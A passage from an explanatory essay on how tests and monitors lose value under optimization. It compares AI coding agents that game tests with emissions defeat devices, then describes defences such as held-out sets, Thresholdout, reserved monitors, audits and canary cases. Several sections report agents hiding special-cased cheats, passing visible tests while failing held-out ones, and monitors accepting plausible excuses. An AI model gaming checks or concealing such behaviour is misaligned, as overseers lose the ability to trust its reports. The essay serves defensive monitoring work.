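When asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 instances. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52. A language model that read only the final reports caught every cheat, so asking the agent what it did may be an easy and useful check. But Ghosh's study covers only short puzzles and one family of models, and monitors have done worse on complex work. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. They sometimes accepted an agent's claim that the wrong behaviour was needed for compatibility with older software. The shop's monitor makes a similar mistake when it accepts a plausible policy reason for a refund.

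### When an honest solution exists

Impossible tasks show what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly, a situation that is unusual in ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 solvable tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. The agent could see tests of individual features, but not the held-out tests, which checked whether the features worked together as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might group records, while a held-out test might combine grouping with several other operations.

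Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. The largest of these gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. In tasks of more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and none of the held-out ones. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs also had large gaps.

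More capable models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Giving an agent more rounds of revision didn't reliably shrink the gaps, and the worst ones often grew as the search went on.

An agent that tries to build a working database but gets the interactions wrong will pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones, so Zhao and colleagues are too broad in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states explicitly that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking. Some of the SpecBench programs clearly did exploit the tests, including one with 2,900 lines that memorised test inputs. Whether the agent exploited the tests or made a mistake, the user gets a broken program, and the visible tests don't reveal it.

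### Why a developer's fix usually works

Human developers do much better than GenProg. Qi and colleagues report that human patches are typically correct and usually add or change program logic instead of deleting it. The comparison somewhat favors humans, because their patches come from changes that software projects have accepted. But selection alone can't easily explain a difference this large.

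Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the tests don't contain. A developer knows what the program is for, can trace a failure to the line that caused it, and will reject a patch that removes a feature people use. Tools also improve with more information. Prophet uses past human patches to learn which edits tend to be correct, and it found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, while GenProg found two. Part of that gain may come from the wider range of edits Prophet can consider.

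People do worse when they have less information. Smith and colleagues' students learned only how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, and their grade depended on that number. Their fixes also overfitted, and neither repair tool overfitted significantly less. The students were beginners, so the result may not generalize to professionals. But an engineer who looks only at the weekly flag count has about as much information as those students.

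Good tests also make fixes better. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tool had worked with a larger share of the instructor's suite. Tests the instructor wrote from the assignment's requirements produced much better patches than tests generated by software from a model solution. This supports one idea behind test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code: a test derived from finished code may only record what the code already does, not what it should do. A developer or an agent can still fit the code to tests written first, but those tests give an honest developer a clearer target.

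### What separates a repair from a way around the tests

Better tests help a repair tool find a correct patch only if the tool can make the necessary edits. Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed GenProg's incorrect patches. When they added these tests and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. A later tool could make correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those repairs. For the rest, it could either produce a wrong patch or fail. Failing is better because someone then knows that the defect is still there.

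Impossible tasks put a coding agent in the same position. The option to stop worked so well for GPT-5 partly because it gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without passing. A team whose manager demands zero flags by Friday may have no such option. If the engineers can edit only the prompt, and the fault is in the order tool, the edits most likely to bring the flag count to zero are those that hide the late payments.

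When a correct repair is possible, whether it gets made depends on whether it is easier to find than a way around the tests, and on what the person or program making the edits knows besides the score. The engineer who traced the late refund to a missing delivery date had the policy, the transcript and access to the faulty tool. A new test, such as a delivery 31 days ago, can confirm the repair if someone checks the payment as well as the flag.

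## How vehicles came to pass emissions tests and pollute on the road

Carmakers must pass an emissions test before they can sell a new model, and anyone with the right instruments can then measure what the car emits on the road. The two results have often differed, sometimes because engineers cheated, but also when they followed the rules.

### A drive on rollers

A laboratory tests a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a driving cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse its exhaust. The US cycle FTP-75 imitates a city trip with frequent stops. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of the software in diesel cars, reports that the cycle lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour.

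Regulators publish the test cycle and fix conditions such as the laboratory's temperature, so that an independent tester can repeat a result and compare cars fairly. But manufacturers then know exactly which 31 minutes of driving will count. If emission control uses fuel, reduces power or costs money, they have a reason to make it work best during the test.

Some manufacturers have fitted cars with defeat devices, which weaken emission controls outside test conditions. Manufacturers can also tune a car to the test. The car then runs the same way in the laboratory and on the road, but its design and the permitted test settings lower the laboratory result more than they lower emissions on the road.

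### What the law counts as a defeat device

US regulations define a defeat device as a design element that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. They make exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially includes, preventing damage or accidents, starting the engine, and emergency vehicles. The European definition is very similar. *Light-Duty Vehicles*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, lists engine protection and safe operation as grounds for an exception.

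Under this definition, whether something is a defeat device depends on its effect, not the engineer's intent. However, the Clean Air Act, the US law behind the regulations, bans devices that intentionally circumvent the standards, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. When the agency investigates a design, the manufacturer has to show that the design doesn't unnecessarily weaken emission control in normal driving, under a rule reproduced by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network.

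An early case shows why a definition based on effect is useful. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The official test took place with the air conditioning off, so an engineer could make the change just to stop the stalling and the test would not detect the extra carbon monoxide.

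The exception for engine protection is harder to apply. Sending some exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness, but it also produces more soot, which fills the car's soot filter. A manufacturer can therefore often claim that it cut NOx control to protect the engine.

### Diesel engines that met the limits only in the city

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines that together held 95% of the US market agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges over defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. The engines met the limits in the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway, according to the US Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The government estimated the excess at more than 1.3 million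 tons in 1998, or 6% of all NOx from US vehicles and industry. The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 when it tested one company's engine.

The test imitated stop-and-go city driving, but the excess emissions came from a fuel-saving mode used at highway speeds (Heavy Duty Trucking, 1998). Truck owners care about highway fuel costs, so engineers had a commercial reason to program such a mode regardless of the test. The manufacturers denied polluting illegally, and Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports their claim that the EPA had known about the designs. The settlement did not resolve that dispute.

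The civil penalty of $83.4 million came to about $64 per engine, though the companies also had to pay for cleaner engines, recalls and research. Their heavy engines also had to pass extra tests intended to reveal any new defeat devices. Those tests didn't cover cars, and eight years later Volkswagen began building a defeat device for its cars.

### Three cars in California

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on five routes in California with portable instruments on board. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, with about $69,000 in funding, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

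The cars had to meet a limit of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the following results. The laboratory figures come from tests of two of the cars at a California government facility.

| Car | Main NOx control | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
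|---|---|---|---|
| A | A catalyst that traps NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 37% of the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route | – |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They also began the road tests with warm engines, which should have produced less NOx than a laboratory test that includes a cold start.

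Car C had the same kind of NOx control as car B but mostly kept within the limit. On a journey of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged about six times the limit, although it met the limit when cruising at a steady speed on flat road.

Three laboratory tests of car B agreed closely, so more of them would only have confirmed the low emissions figure. A different kind of measurement revealed the problem. Similarly, if the refund shop's monitor has a systematic blind spot, testing it on fresh conversations won't reveal the flaw.

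Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not identify a cause. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars with high emissions had Volkswagen engines.

### Eighteen months of questions

The EPA and the California Air Resources Board spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the results, and ran further tests themselves. Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered software and hardware "fixes" while hiding the real cause. In March 2015, the California regulator approved a new version of the company's larger diesel engine after staff at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, falsely assured it that the engine did not have the same problem.

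By the summer, regulators were threatening not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August an employee disobeyed instructions and told the California regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. It covered about 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

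In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion (US Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The fine came to about $4,700 for each of the roughly 590,000 vehicles the case covered by then. Contag and colleagues point out that regulators have to rely on heavy fines because laboratory tests can hardly ever expose this kind of software. But fines deter only people who expect to be caught, and Volkswagen had sold affected cars for about six years before regulators found out.

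### Who knew, and how the software grew

According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement, published by the US Department of Justice, the scheme began in 2006, when supervisors realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US emissions limit and attract enough buyers. Engineers adapted an idea from Audi's software, which could recognise an official test and run the engine in a cleaner mode until the test ended.

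In May 2006 one engineer wrote that the Audi function was pure cycle-beating and that the company absolutely could not use it in that form for the US project. That autumn, other engineers took their objections to a senior supervisor, who decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

Running the larger engines in the clean mode all the time would have used more urea solution, which would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent services. Running the smaller engines that way would have put more load on the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, that filter could last only about 50,000 miles in normal use, although the rules required 120,000.

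In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the equipment. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test. Some again raised concerns, but a supervisor approved the change in April 2013. The company installed it in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

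The update addressed a real fault, so it would have appeared as a success in a record of breakdowns and repairs, but it also made the cheating more precise. A deployer's engineers can unintentionally make a similar change, such as an edit that stops an agent from refusing valid refunds but also hides invalid ones from the monitor.

Contag and colleagues reconstructed more of the history from technical documents and the software itself. Their analysis tool found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software versions for one engine controller made by the supplier Bosch. The 406 versions spanned eight years, and in 247 of them the researchers confirmed that the device changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. These figures count software versions, not cars, and much of the sample came from Volkswagen's repair portal, so they don't measure how common defeat devices were across the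 industry.

The documents describe a function that grew steadily. In June 2005, it affected two engine subsystems and contained no profiles of official tests. By March 2009, it affected ten subsystems and contained seven profiles. Software from December 2014, when the California regulator was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't turn on a dynamometer. Each addition could build on the existing mechanism, so later versions needed far less invention than the first.

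Other manufacturers used simpler methods. Contag and colleagues found that one Fiat model cleaned its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had been running for longer than a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test or limit their emission controls to tests. The tool that found Volkswagen's software searched for code that made comparisons with official driving cycles, so it could not have found Fiat's software, which used only a timer. In the technical talk *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger describe examining the software of dozens of engine controllers. More often than not, courts accepted that the functions Domke had picked out as suspicious were defeat devices.

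### Official figures that fell faster than emissions

Carbon dioxide (CO2) provides the better evidence on tuning. A car's CO2 emissions depend mainly on how much fuel it burns. The EU uses official laboratory figures to determine whether a manufacturer has met its CO2 targets. The European Commission acknowledges that the targets therefore reduce emissions only if those figures represent real driving.

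A manufacturer can tune a car to the test without hidden software. If the rules allow a range of laboratory temperatures, it can choose the most favourable one. It can fit tyres that roll easily, or an engine that switches off when the car stops, which saves more fuel in a test with many stops than on a motorway. Many such choices are legal, and some save fuel on the road too. But if ten choices each lower the laboratory figure by 2% and have no effect on the road, the official figure falls by 18%, and real emissions are 22% above it.

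Researchers usually express the difference as:

gap = (on-road CO2 / official CO2) − 1

*Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the European campaign group Transport & Environment, estimates that the gap grew from 9% in 2000 to 42% in 2017 under the old European test. Europe then began to replace that test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). newmobility.news (2024) gives the ICCT's figures for the first years of the WLTP, which come from the research behind the ICCT's series *From Laboratory to Road*.

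| Period | Test | Fall in official CO2 | Fall in on-road CO2 | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2017 | Old European test | 31% | 10% | 9% | 42% |
| 2018–2022 | WLTP | 7.3% | 2.3% | 8% | About 14% |

The last figure follows from the others, since 1.08 × 0.977 / 0.927 ≈ 1.14. Working towards the test produced real savings in both periods, but only about a third of the official improvement appeared on the road. The two rows come from different organisations and may cover somewhat different cars, so the close match between them could be partly coincidence.

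Manufacturers' choices probably don't explain the whole gap between test and road emissions. The European carmakers' association told Euractiv that fuel use depends on traffic, terrain, load, weather and driving style, and that data from cars' on-board meters did not yet go back far enough to describe trends (reply reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, estimates from fuel-card records that a lower daytime speed limit on Dutch motorways cut CO2 from petrol and diesel cars by about 3%, with no change to the cars. Faster driving or heavier traffic could likewise widen the gap.

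TNO also found a growing gap between the official and real-world energy consumption of electric cars. It attributes most of the rise in real-world consumption to heavier vehicles. The added weight doesn't explain why the same fleet's official consumption fell slightly, but tuning the cars to the test might.

This gradual change resembles the refund shop more closely than Volkswagen's fraud does, because the shop's flag count can improve faster than its payments without anyone deceiving anybody.

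### What changing the test achieved

The new test brought official figures closer to reality. In 2017 the ICCT expected WLTP to cut the gap by about half, according to CleanTechnica (2017). It later estimated that the gap fell from 33% to 8% in 2018. The 33% starting point is lower than Transport & Environment's 42%, which shows how much these estimates depend on the data. Drivers and roads can't have changed enough in one year to explain a drop of 25 percentage points, so most of it must have come from the change of test.

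The gap began growing again under WLTP. Peter Mock, the ICCT's managing director for Europe, had warned in 2017 that the new test contained new loopholes. In the table, the gap grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year after 2018, compared with 1.9 under the old test. The new test reduced the gap at once but only slightly slowed its growth. The ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, the tenth report in its series, found in 2026 that WLTP is still much more representative than the old test, but the gap is slowly widening.

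Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a charged battery or fuel, have a far larger gap. Their official CO2 figure depends on an assumption about how much people drive on the battery. The 2026 report found that their emissions on the road were about five times the official values, and that this gap was growing quickly. The EU corrected the assumption in 2025, but Mock says the official figures are still inaccurate and newer models emit more than older ones. A manufacturer can lower the official figure by fitting a larger battery, but the reduction on the road depends on whether owners charge it.

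This weakens one defence of laboratory figures. The carmakers' association says their main purpose is to let customers compare cars, and customers can still do that if the gap between laboratory and road emissions is the same for every car. But suppose a petrol car has an official figure of 150 grams per kilometre and a plug-in hybrid has one of 40. If the petrol car emits 14% more than its official figure on the road and the hybrid emits five times its own, the petrol car would emit about 171 grams and the hybrid 200, reversing their ranking. By contrast, when Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs, the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

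The 2026 figures draw on fuel consumption records from the cars themselves, which did not exist on this scale under the old test. New cars in the EU have kept these records since 2021, and the ICCT's analysis used those from about 8 million vehicles, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The European Environment Agency published its newest set in September 2026, with data from 58 manufacturers on vehicles first registered between 2021 and 2024.

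Records like these are harder to game by tuning the car, because a car that uses less fuel in everyday driving achieves the purpose of the rules. A manufacturer could still interfere with the meter, but TNO reports that drivers' fuel-card records and the on-board data can be used to verify each other.

Measuring the gap can close it only if regulators act on what they find. The EU plans another correction for plug-in hybrids in 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

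Regulators moved some of the testing for pollutants such as NOx onto the road. By late 2017, Europe had on-road limits for air pollutants, and Mock wanted a similar limit for CO2. In the United States, Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed them. The EPA also told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Less predictable tests make it harder for software to recognise a test. They are less effective against a car that performs well in all the tested conditions and badly in others.

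### Where the comparison with AI monitors fails

The most obvious difference is intent. Volkswagen's supervisors knew their cars exceeded the limit and hid it for years, whereas an engineer who edits a prompt until the flags stop may sincerely believe the agent has improved. Honest engineers are more likely to fix a problem when someone shows it to them, but they have less reason to look for one. The CO2 figures suggest a large gap between test and road emissions can develop without a secret plan.

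The tests also differ. A driving cycle is public, stays the same for years and lasts about half an hour, after which the car leaves the laboratory. The shop's monitor reads real sessions every week, so the agent is always under observation. Its misbehaviour goes unnoticed because of the monitor's blind spots, not because the agent recognises a test. The shop can also change its monitor at any time, for better or worse, whereas no carmaker can change the official cycle on its own.

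NOx is also easier to measure than many of the harms an AI agent can do. A gas analyser measures the exhaust directly, whatever the car's software does, so nobody has to interpret data the car reports about itself. Refunds are nearly as easy to check, because staff can compare each payment with the delivery date and the policy. Outcomes can be checked independently for some other agents too. It is much harder to establish whether an agent gave a customer misleading advice, since two careful reviewers may disagree.

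Finally, the excess NOx appeared on most drives. Every car of the same model ran similar software, so testing three cars on the road for a few days was enough to reveal a problem that affected hundreds of thousands. The refund agent makes unauthorised payments too rarely for such a small check to find them reliably, and the next prompt edit could make the check's result out of date.

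## How to keep a monitor informative while engineers iterate

Engineers at the refund shop use the monitor's flags to find faults, and managers use the same flags to judge whether the faults are gone. The more the engineers learn from the flags, the weaker a low count becomes as evidence that the agent is safe. The shop can slow this decline by withholding some evidence from the engineers, checking payments directly and controlling how edits reach customers. Each precaution requires data or staff time, and none of them covers every way a flag can disappear.

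### Locking some cases away

The simplest precaution is to hold out some of the recorded conversations. Wahi's production system does this once, at the start of a search. It runs every test case on the original prompt, then randomly splits the cases into an open part and a held-out part with the same ratio of passes to failures. The models that propose edits receive only the open part. After each edit, the system reads only the pass rate from the held-out part, never the individual failures. It warns if the pass rate rises on the open cases but not on the held-out ones.

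Small locked sets give weak warnings. Most of Wahi's locked sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no locked set. If the shop locked 40 of its 200 conversations, the margin of error on that set would be about 21 points even before anyone had used it for feedback.

If the pass rate on locked cases influences an engineer's next edit, it is feedback, so the overfitting bound applies to those cases too. Researchers have designed two methods for limiting this feedback.

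### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for analysts who want to check many ideas against the same held-out data. Suppose a company larger than the shop has 4,000 conversations and splits them at random into 2,000 open and 2,000 locked ones. Engineers can study the open ones freely. For each new version of the agent, a program does the following:

1. It measures the rate of unauthorised payments on both sets.
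2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, here about 4 percentage points, it reports the open rate, which the engineers could have calculated themselves.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the locked rate plus a little random noise and deducts one from a budget, here ten.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering, and the company needs new locked conversations.

| Version | Open rate | Locked rate | Rate the engineers see | Budget left |
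|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 14% | 15% | 14% | 10 |
| 3 | 4% | 13% | 13.4% | 9 |
| 4 | 11% | 12% | 11% | 9 |

Version 3 contains exceptions copied from the open conversations, so it does well only on those. The engineers learn that its real rate is about 13%, but for the other versions they learn only that the two rates are close. The program also adds noise to the threshold, because otherwise an engineer could work out the locked outcomes by changing the agent's behaviour in one conversation at a time and comparing the results.

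In Dwork and colleagues' simulation with random labels, ordinary reuse of the holdout produced a false accuracy of 63%. With Thresholdout, the same analyst hardly overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. When 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly linked to the label, the analyst still found a good predictor using Thresholdout.

The mathematical guarantee is less practical. Suppose the company wants answers on 100 versions, all within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of ten. The theorem requires about 14 million locked conversations. Giving each version its own fresh set of 415 would match that accuracy with 41,500. The theorem's sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, so it needs less data than fresh sets only above roughly 30,000 versions. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the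 proof's settings for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a method for public competitions that gives even less feedback. A program scores each version on the locked cases and compares the result with the best rate it has reported so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin (2 points in this example), the program reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

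| Version | Locked rate | Rate the engineers see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 26% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 26% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 24% |

Versions 2 and 4 may be slightly better than the versions before them, or just lucky. The engineers can't build on any luck because they never see it.

Blum and Hardt attacked two leaderboards with submissions designed to inflate the score. Kaggle's method soon became inaccurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real entries from a Kaggle photo competition, the two methods produced very similar rankings. Under the published bound, the possible error on 10,000 cases grows from roughly 15 points after 20 versions to about 20 after a million. With the shop's 200 conversations, it exceeds 50 points even after 20 versions, which is too large to be useful.

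The Ladder also gets weaker if one person can keep several records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineers who each track their own best version could need about five times as much data, so a team should share a single record.

Both methods make it harder to see which small edits helped. That may not matter much, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did as well when they learned only about new records. But neither method shows why a version failed, so engineers still need to read the open transcripts.

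### Why fresh cases need a different monitor

In the examples above, the company measures unauthorised payments. If it measures the monitor's flags instead, locked cases and rationed feedback offer much less protection. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 18 sessions out of 10,000. There could be 20 harmful sessions with a catch rate of 90%, or 180 with a catch rate of 10%. Reading flags on another 10,000 sessions gives a better estimate of how often the monitor correctly flags a session, but doesn't help the company tell which explanation is right.

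Thresholdout can't detect the problem either. A blind spot lowers the flag rate equally in open and locked conversations, so the two rates agree and the program reports no overfitting.

A team can help keep its monitoring informative by running a second, reserved monitor on the same sessions and hiding its results from the people who edit the agent. Before each release, someone else checks whether the reserved monitor has found harm that the first one missed.

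A reserved monitor is more useful the less its errors overlap with the main monitor's. Suppose an edit causes the main monitor to miss all 20 harmful sessions, and the reserved monitor usually catches 80% of harmful sessions. If the two monitors' errors are unrelated, the reserved one will flag about 16. If it is a similar language model reading the same transcripts, it may accept the same policy justifications and flag only one or two. A program that compares each payment with the delivery date in the order database is a better choice, because the agent's wording can't affect it.

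The shop shouldn't ignore harm that the reserved monitor finds. Staff outside the engineering team can recover the money and tell the engineers only that the release failed. With less information, the engineers may take longer to fix the problem, and more customers may receive unauthorised payments in the meantime. Giving the engineers the transcripts speeds up the repair but makes the monitor less independent, so the shop should eventually replace that monitor.

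A reserved monitor can also lose value by accident if its results reach the shop's engineers through a shared log or dashboard. Anthropic had a similar accident when reasoning text reached its reward code.

Pressure on one part of what an agent writes can change another part. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens in training when the monitor reads only a model's outputs and not its reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning. Also, because a model writes its output after its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. An instruction to give customers a policy reason could likewise change the agent's reasoning and weaken a reserved monitor that reads that reasoning.

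Monitors can become less accurate even when nobody optimizes against them. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on training with model internals, discusses an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. Before training, general-purpose deception probes scored a dishonest answer above an honest one about 99% of the time. After training, they did so 38% to 66% of the time, although the reward hadn't included any probe. A new probe trained on those tasks still separated cheating from honest work perfectly. A deployer that moves to a new model should therefore retest its reserved monitor on sessions with known outcomes.

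### Auditing sessions without flags

A random audit doesn't depend on any monitor. Each week, staff randomly sample unflagged sessions and compare what the agent did with what the policy allowed. The on-road emissions tests worked similarly, by measuring exhaust in ordinary driving.

If staff find no harm in n sessions, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

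(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A clean sample of 300 sessions therefore gives a limit of about 1%.

A clean sample of 300 is weak evidence about rare harm, because a 1% rate would still mean 100 harmful sessions a week out of 10,000, five times the 20 the shop began with. Even if all 20 continued without flags, the sample would contain none of them about 55% of the time. The shop would need about 1,500 clean sessions to show that the rate is below 0.2%, and 15,000 to show that it has fallen to a tenth of that. Finding one harmful session in 300 is also hard to interpret, because it is compatible with anything from one to about 180 a week.

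The shop can get more from the same effort by sampling where harm is likely. If only 2,000 sessions a week involve a payment, finding no harm in a sample of 300 of them puts the upper limit at about 20 harmful sessions instead of 100. Some of the sample should still come from the other sessions, in case the agent has found a way to compensate customers that nobody has listed as a payment.

Pooling several weeks of audits also helps, but only while the agent stays the same. At 300 sessions a week, it takes 50 weeks to reach 15,000. If engineers release a new version every two weeks, each version gets 600 audited sessions, which gives a limit of 0.5%. Results pooled across versions describe the average of many versions, most of which the shop no longer uses.

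The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful session. If they notice 80%, the limit for 300 clean sessions rises from 1% to 1.25%. If they did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the limit would be about 7%. The shop can estimate what share its reviewers notice by adding a few sessions with known violations to the sample.

An audit of new sessions stays informative for longer than a fixed set of locked cases. Engineers can read the failures it finds and repair the agent, and next week's sample will still be a fair test of the repaired agent. The main danger is that reviewers may consistently miss some kinds of failure, especially harms such as misleading advice.

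### Recording the cause of each flag

A team can also require engineers to state what caused a flag before they change anything. Wahi's system splits these steps between two models. One explains why the cases failed but is not allowed to suggest prompt text, and the other writes the edit from that explanation. This is meant to stop a model from inventing a diagnosis to justify an edit it was already going to make, which people also do.

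A good diagnosis leads to a testable prediction. If the agent paid late refunds because the order tool returned no delivery date, restoring the date should stop late refunds on those orders and leave other refunds unchanged. A vague diagnosis such as "the prompt was unclear" predicts almost nothing except that the monitor will raise fewer flags after the fix.

Wahi also suggests judging a new rule by asking whether it would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. The 30-day limit passes because it comes from the refund policy. A rule that refuses refunds above $140 fails if it was added because three flagged refunds happened to exceed that amount. If the policy did set a limit of $140, the same rule would pass, so a reviewer needs to know where the number came from.

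The shop should log rejected versions and reruns as well as the final edit. Without these records, a version that passed on its twelfth run looks the same as one that passed on its first. Calculating the overfitting bound also requires the number of attempts. Wahi's log records pass rates, retries, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it in every round.

Changes to the monitor need their own entries. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi separates adapting an agent to a fixed evaluator from changing both together, and warns that a defence against one may not work against the other. The shop can isolate the effect of a monitor change by running the old and new settings on the same recorded sessions. If last week's 118 flags fall to 100 under the new settings, the monitor change alone caused the drop, because the recordings are the same.

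### Separating editors from approvers

In Wahi's system, no component can both propose an edit and apply it. A fixed program first checks each proposal and rejects it if, for example, it makes more than two changes to the instructions or adds more than one example. A language model then reviews the text, but it can't overrule a rejection by the fixed program. A coordinating agent applies the edit, reruns the tests and reverses the edit if the pass rate on the open cases has dropped.

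Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections and reversals, including the six edits that lowered the pass rate after the reviewing model had approved them. Three others told the agent to read files or run commands, and two contained too many examples. The checks therefore stopped some bad edits, but Wahi doesn't compare the final prompts with those from a search without the checks. In the one run with full cost records, no check rejected anything.

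The reviews take little compute. In that run, diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and reviewing it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. The larger burden on the shop is staff time, especially if the approver has to check payments.

An approver also needs to see where an edit appears in the prompt. In one of Wahi's repairs, an instruction not to call unavailable tools fixed only two of four failing cases, because it came after a line instructing the agent to read a file first. Nearly the same instruction, marked as a priority and moved above that line, fixed all four. An approver who saw only the added sentence would have had little reason to expect the first version to fail.

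Repeated submissions can also tailor edits to the approver. Wahi's optimizer gets up to three attempts and remembers earlier objections, so an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit that approver. An engineer who keeps resubmitting a change to the same manager learns the same way. Having a different approver review the last attempt would reduce the problem.

Requiring a separate approver doesn't help if the approver wants the same result as the engineers. Volkswagen's engineers needed their supervisors' approval, but the supervisors also wanted the cars to pass emissions tests. At the shop, the approver shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on a low flag count.

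### Canary cases

Wahi recommends adding a canary case, which no honest agent can pass, to each test suite. A perfect score then triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. The idea came from an accidental canary that exposed agents copying saved answers. On six test suites, agents that found the answers scored 100% every time, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench entirely from tasks that an honest agent can't pass.

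A canary takes almost no effort to add and can reveal a leak nobody has thought of. But it works only if the agent copies every answer it finds, so an agent that deliberately failed the canary would escape detection. Wahi hasn't seen an agent do this.

The shop could adapt the idea by keeping a recording in which the agent pays $900 on an order delivered 90 days earlier, without a manager's approval, and running it through the monitor every week. Edits to the agent can't change the recording, so if the monitor stops flagging it, either somebody has changed the monitor or the monitor can no longer read its input. This test would catch a raised threshold or a broken log format, but it wouldn't show whether the monitor misses subtly disguised violations, because the recorded violation is obvious. Engineers who know about the recording could also make sure the monitor always flags it.

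### Which monitors engineers may learn from

Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever use their best monitors to train a model. Deployers have to make a similar choice.

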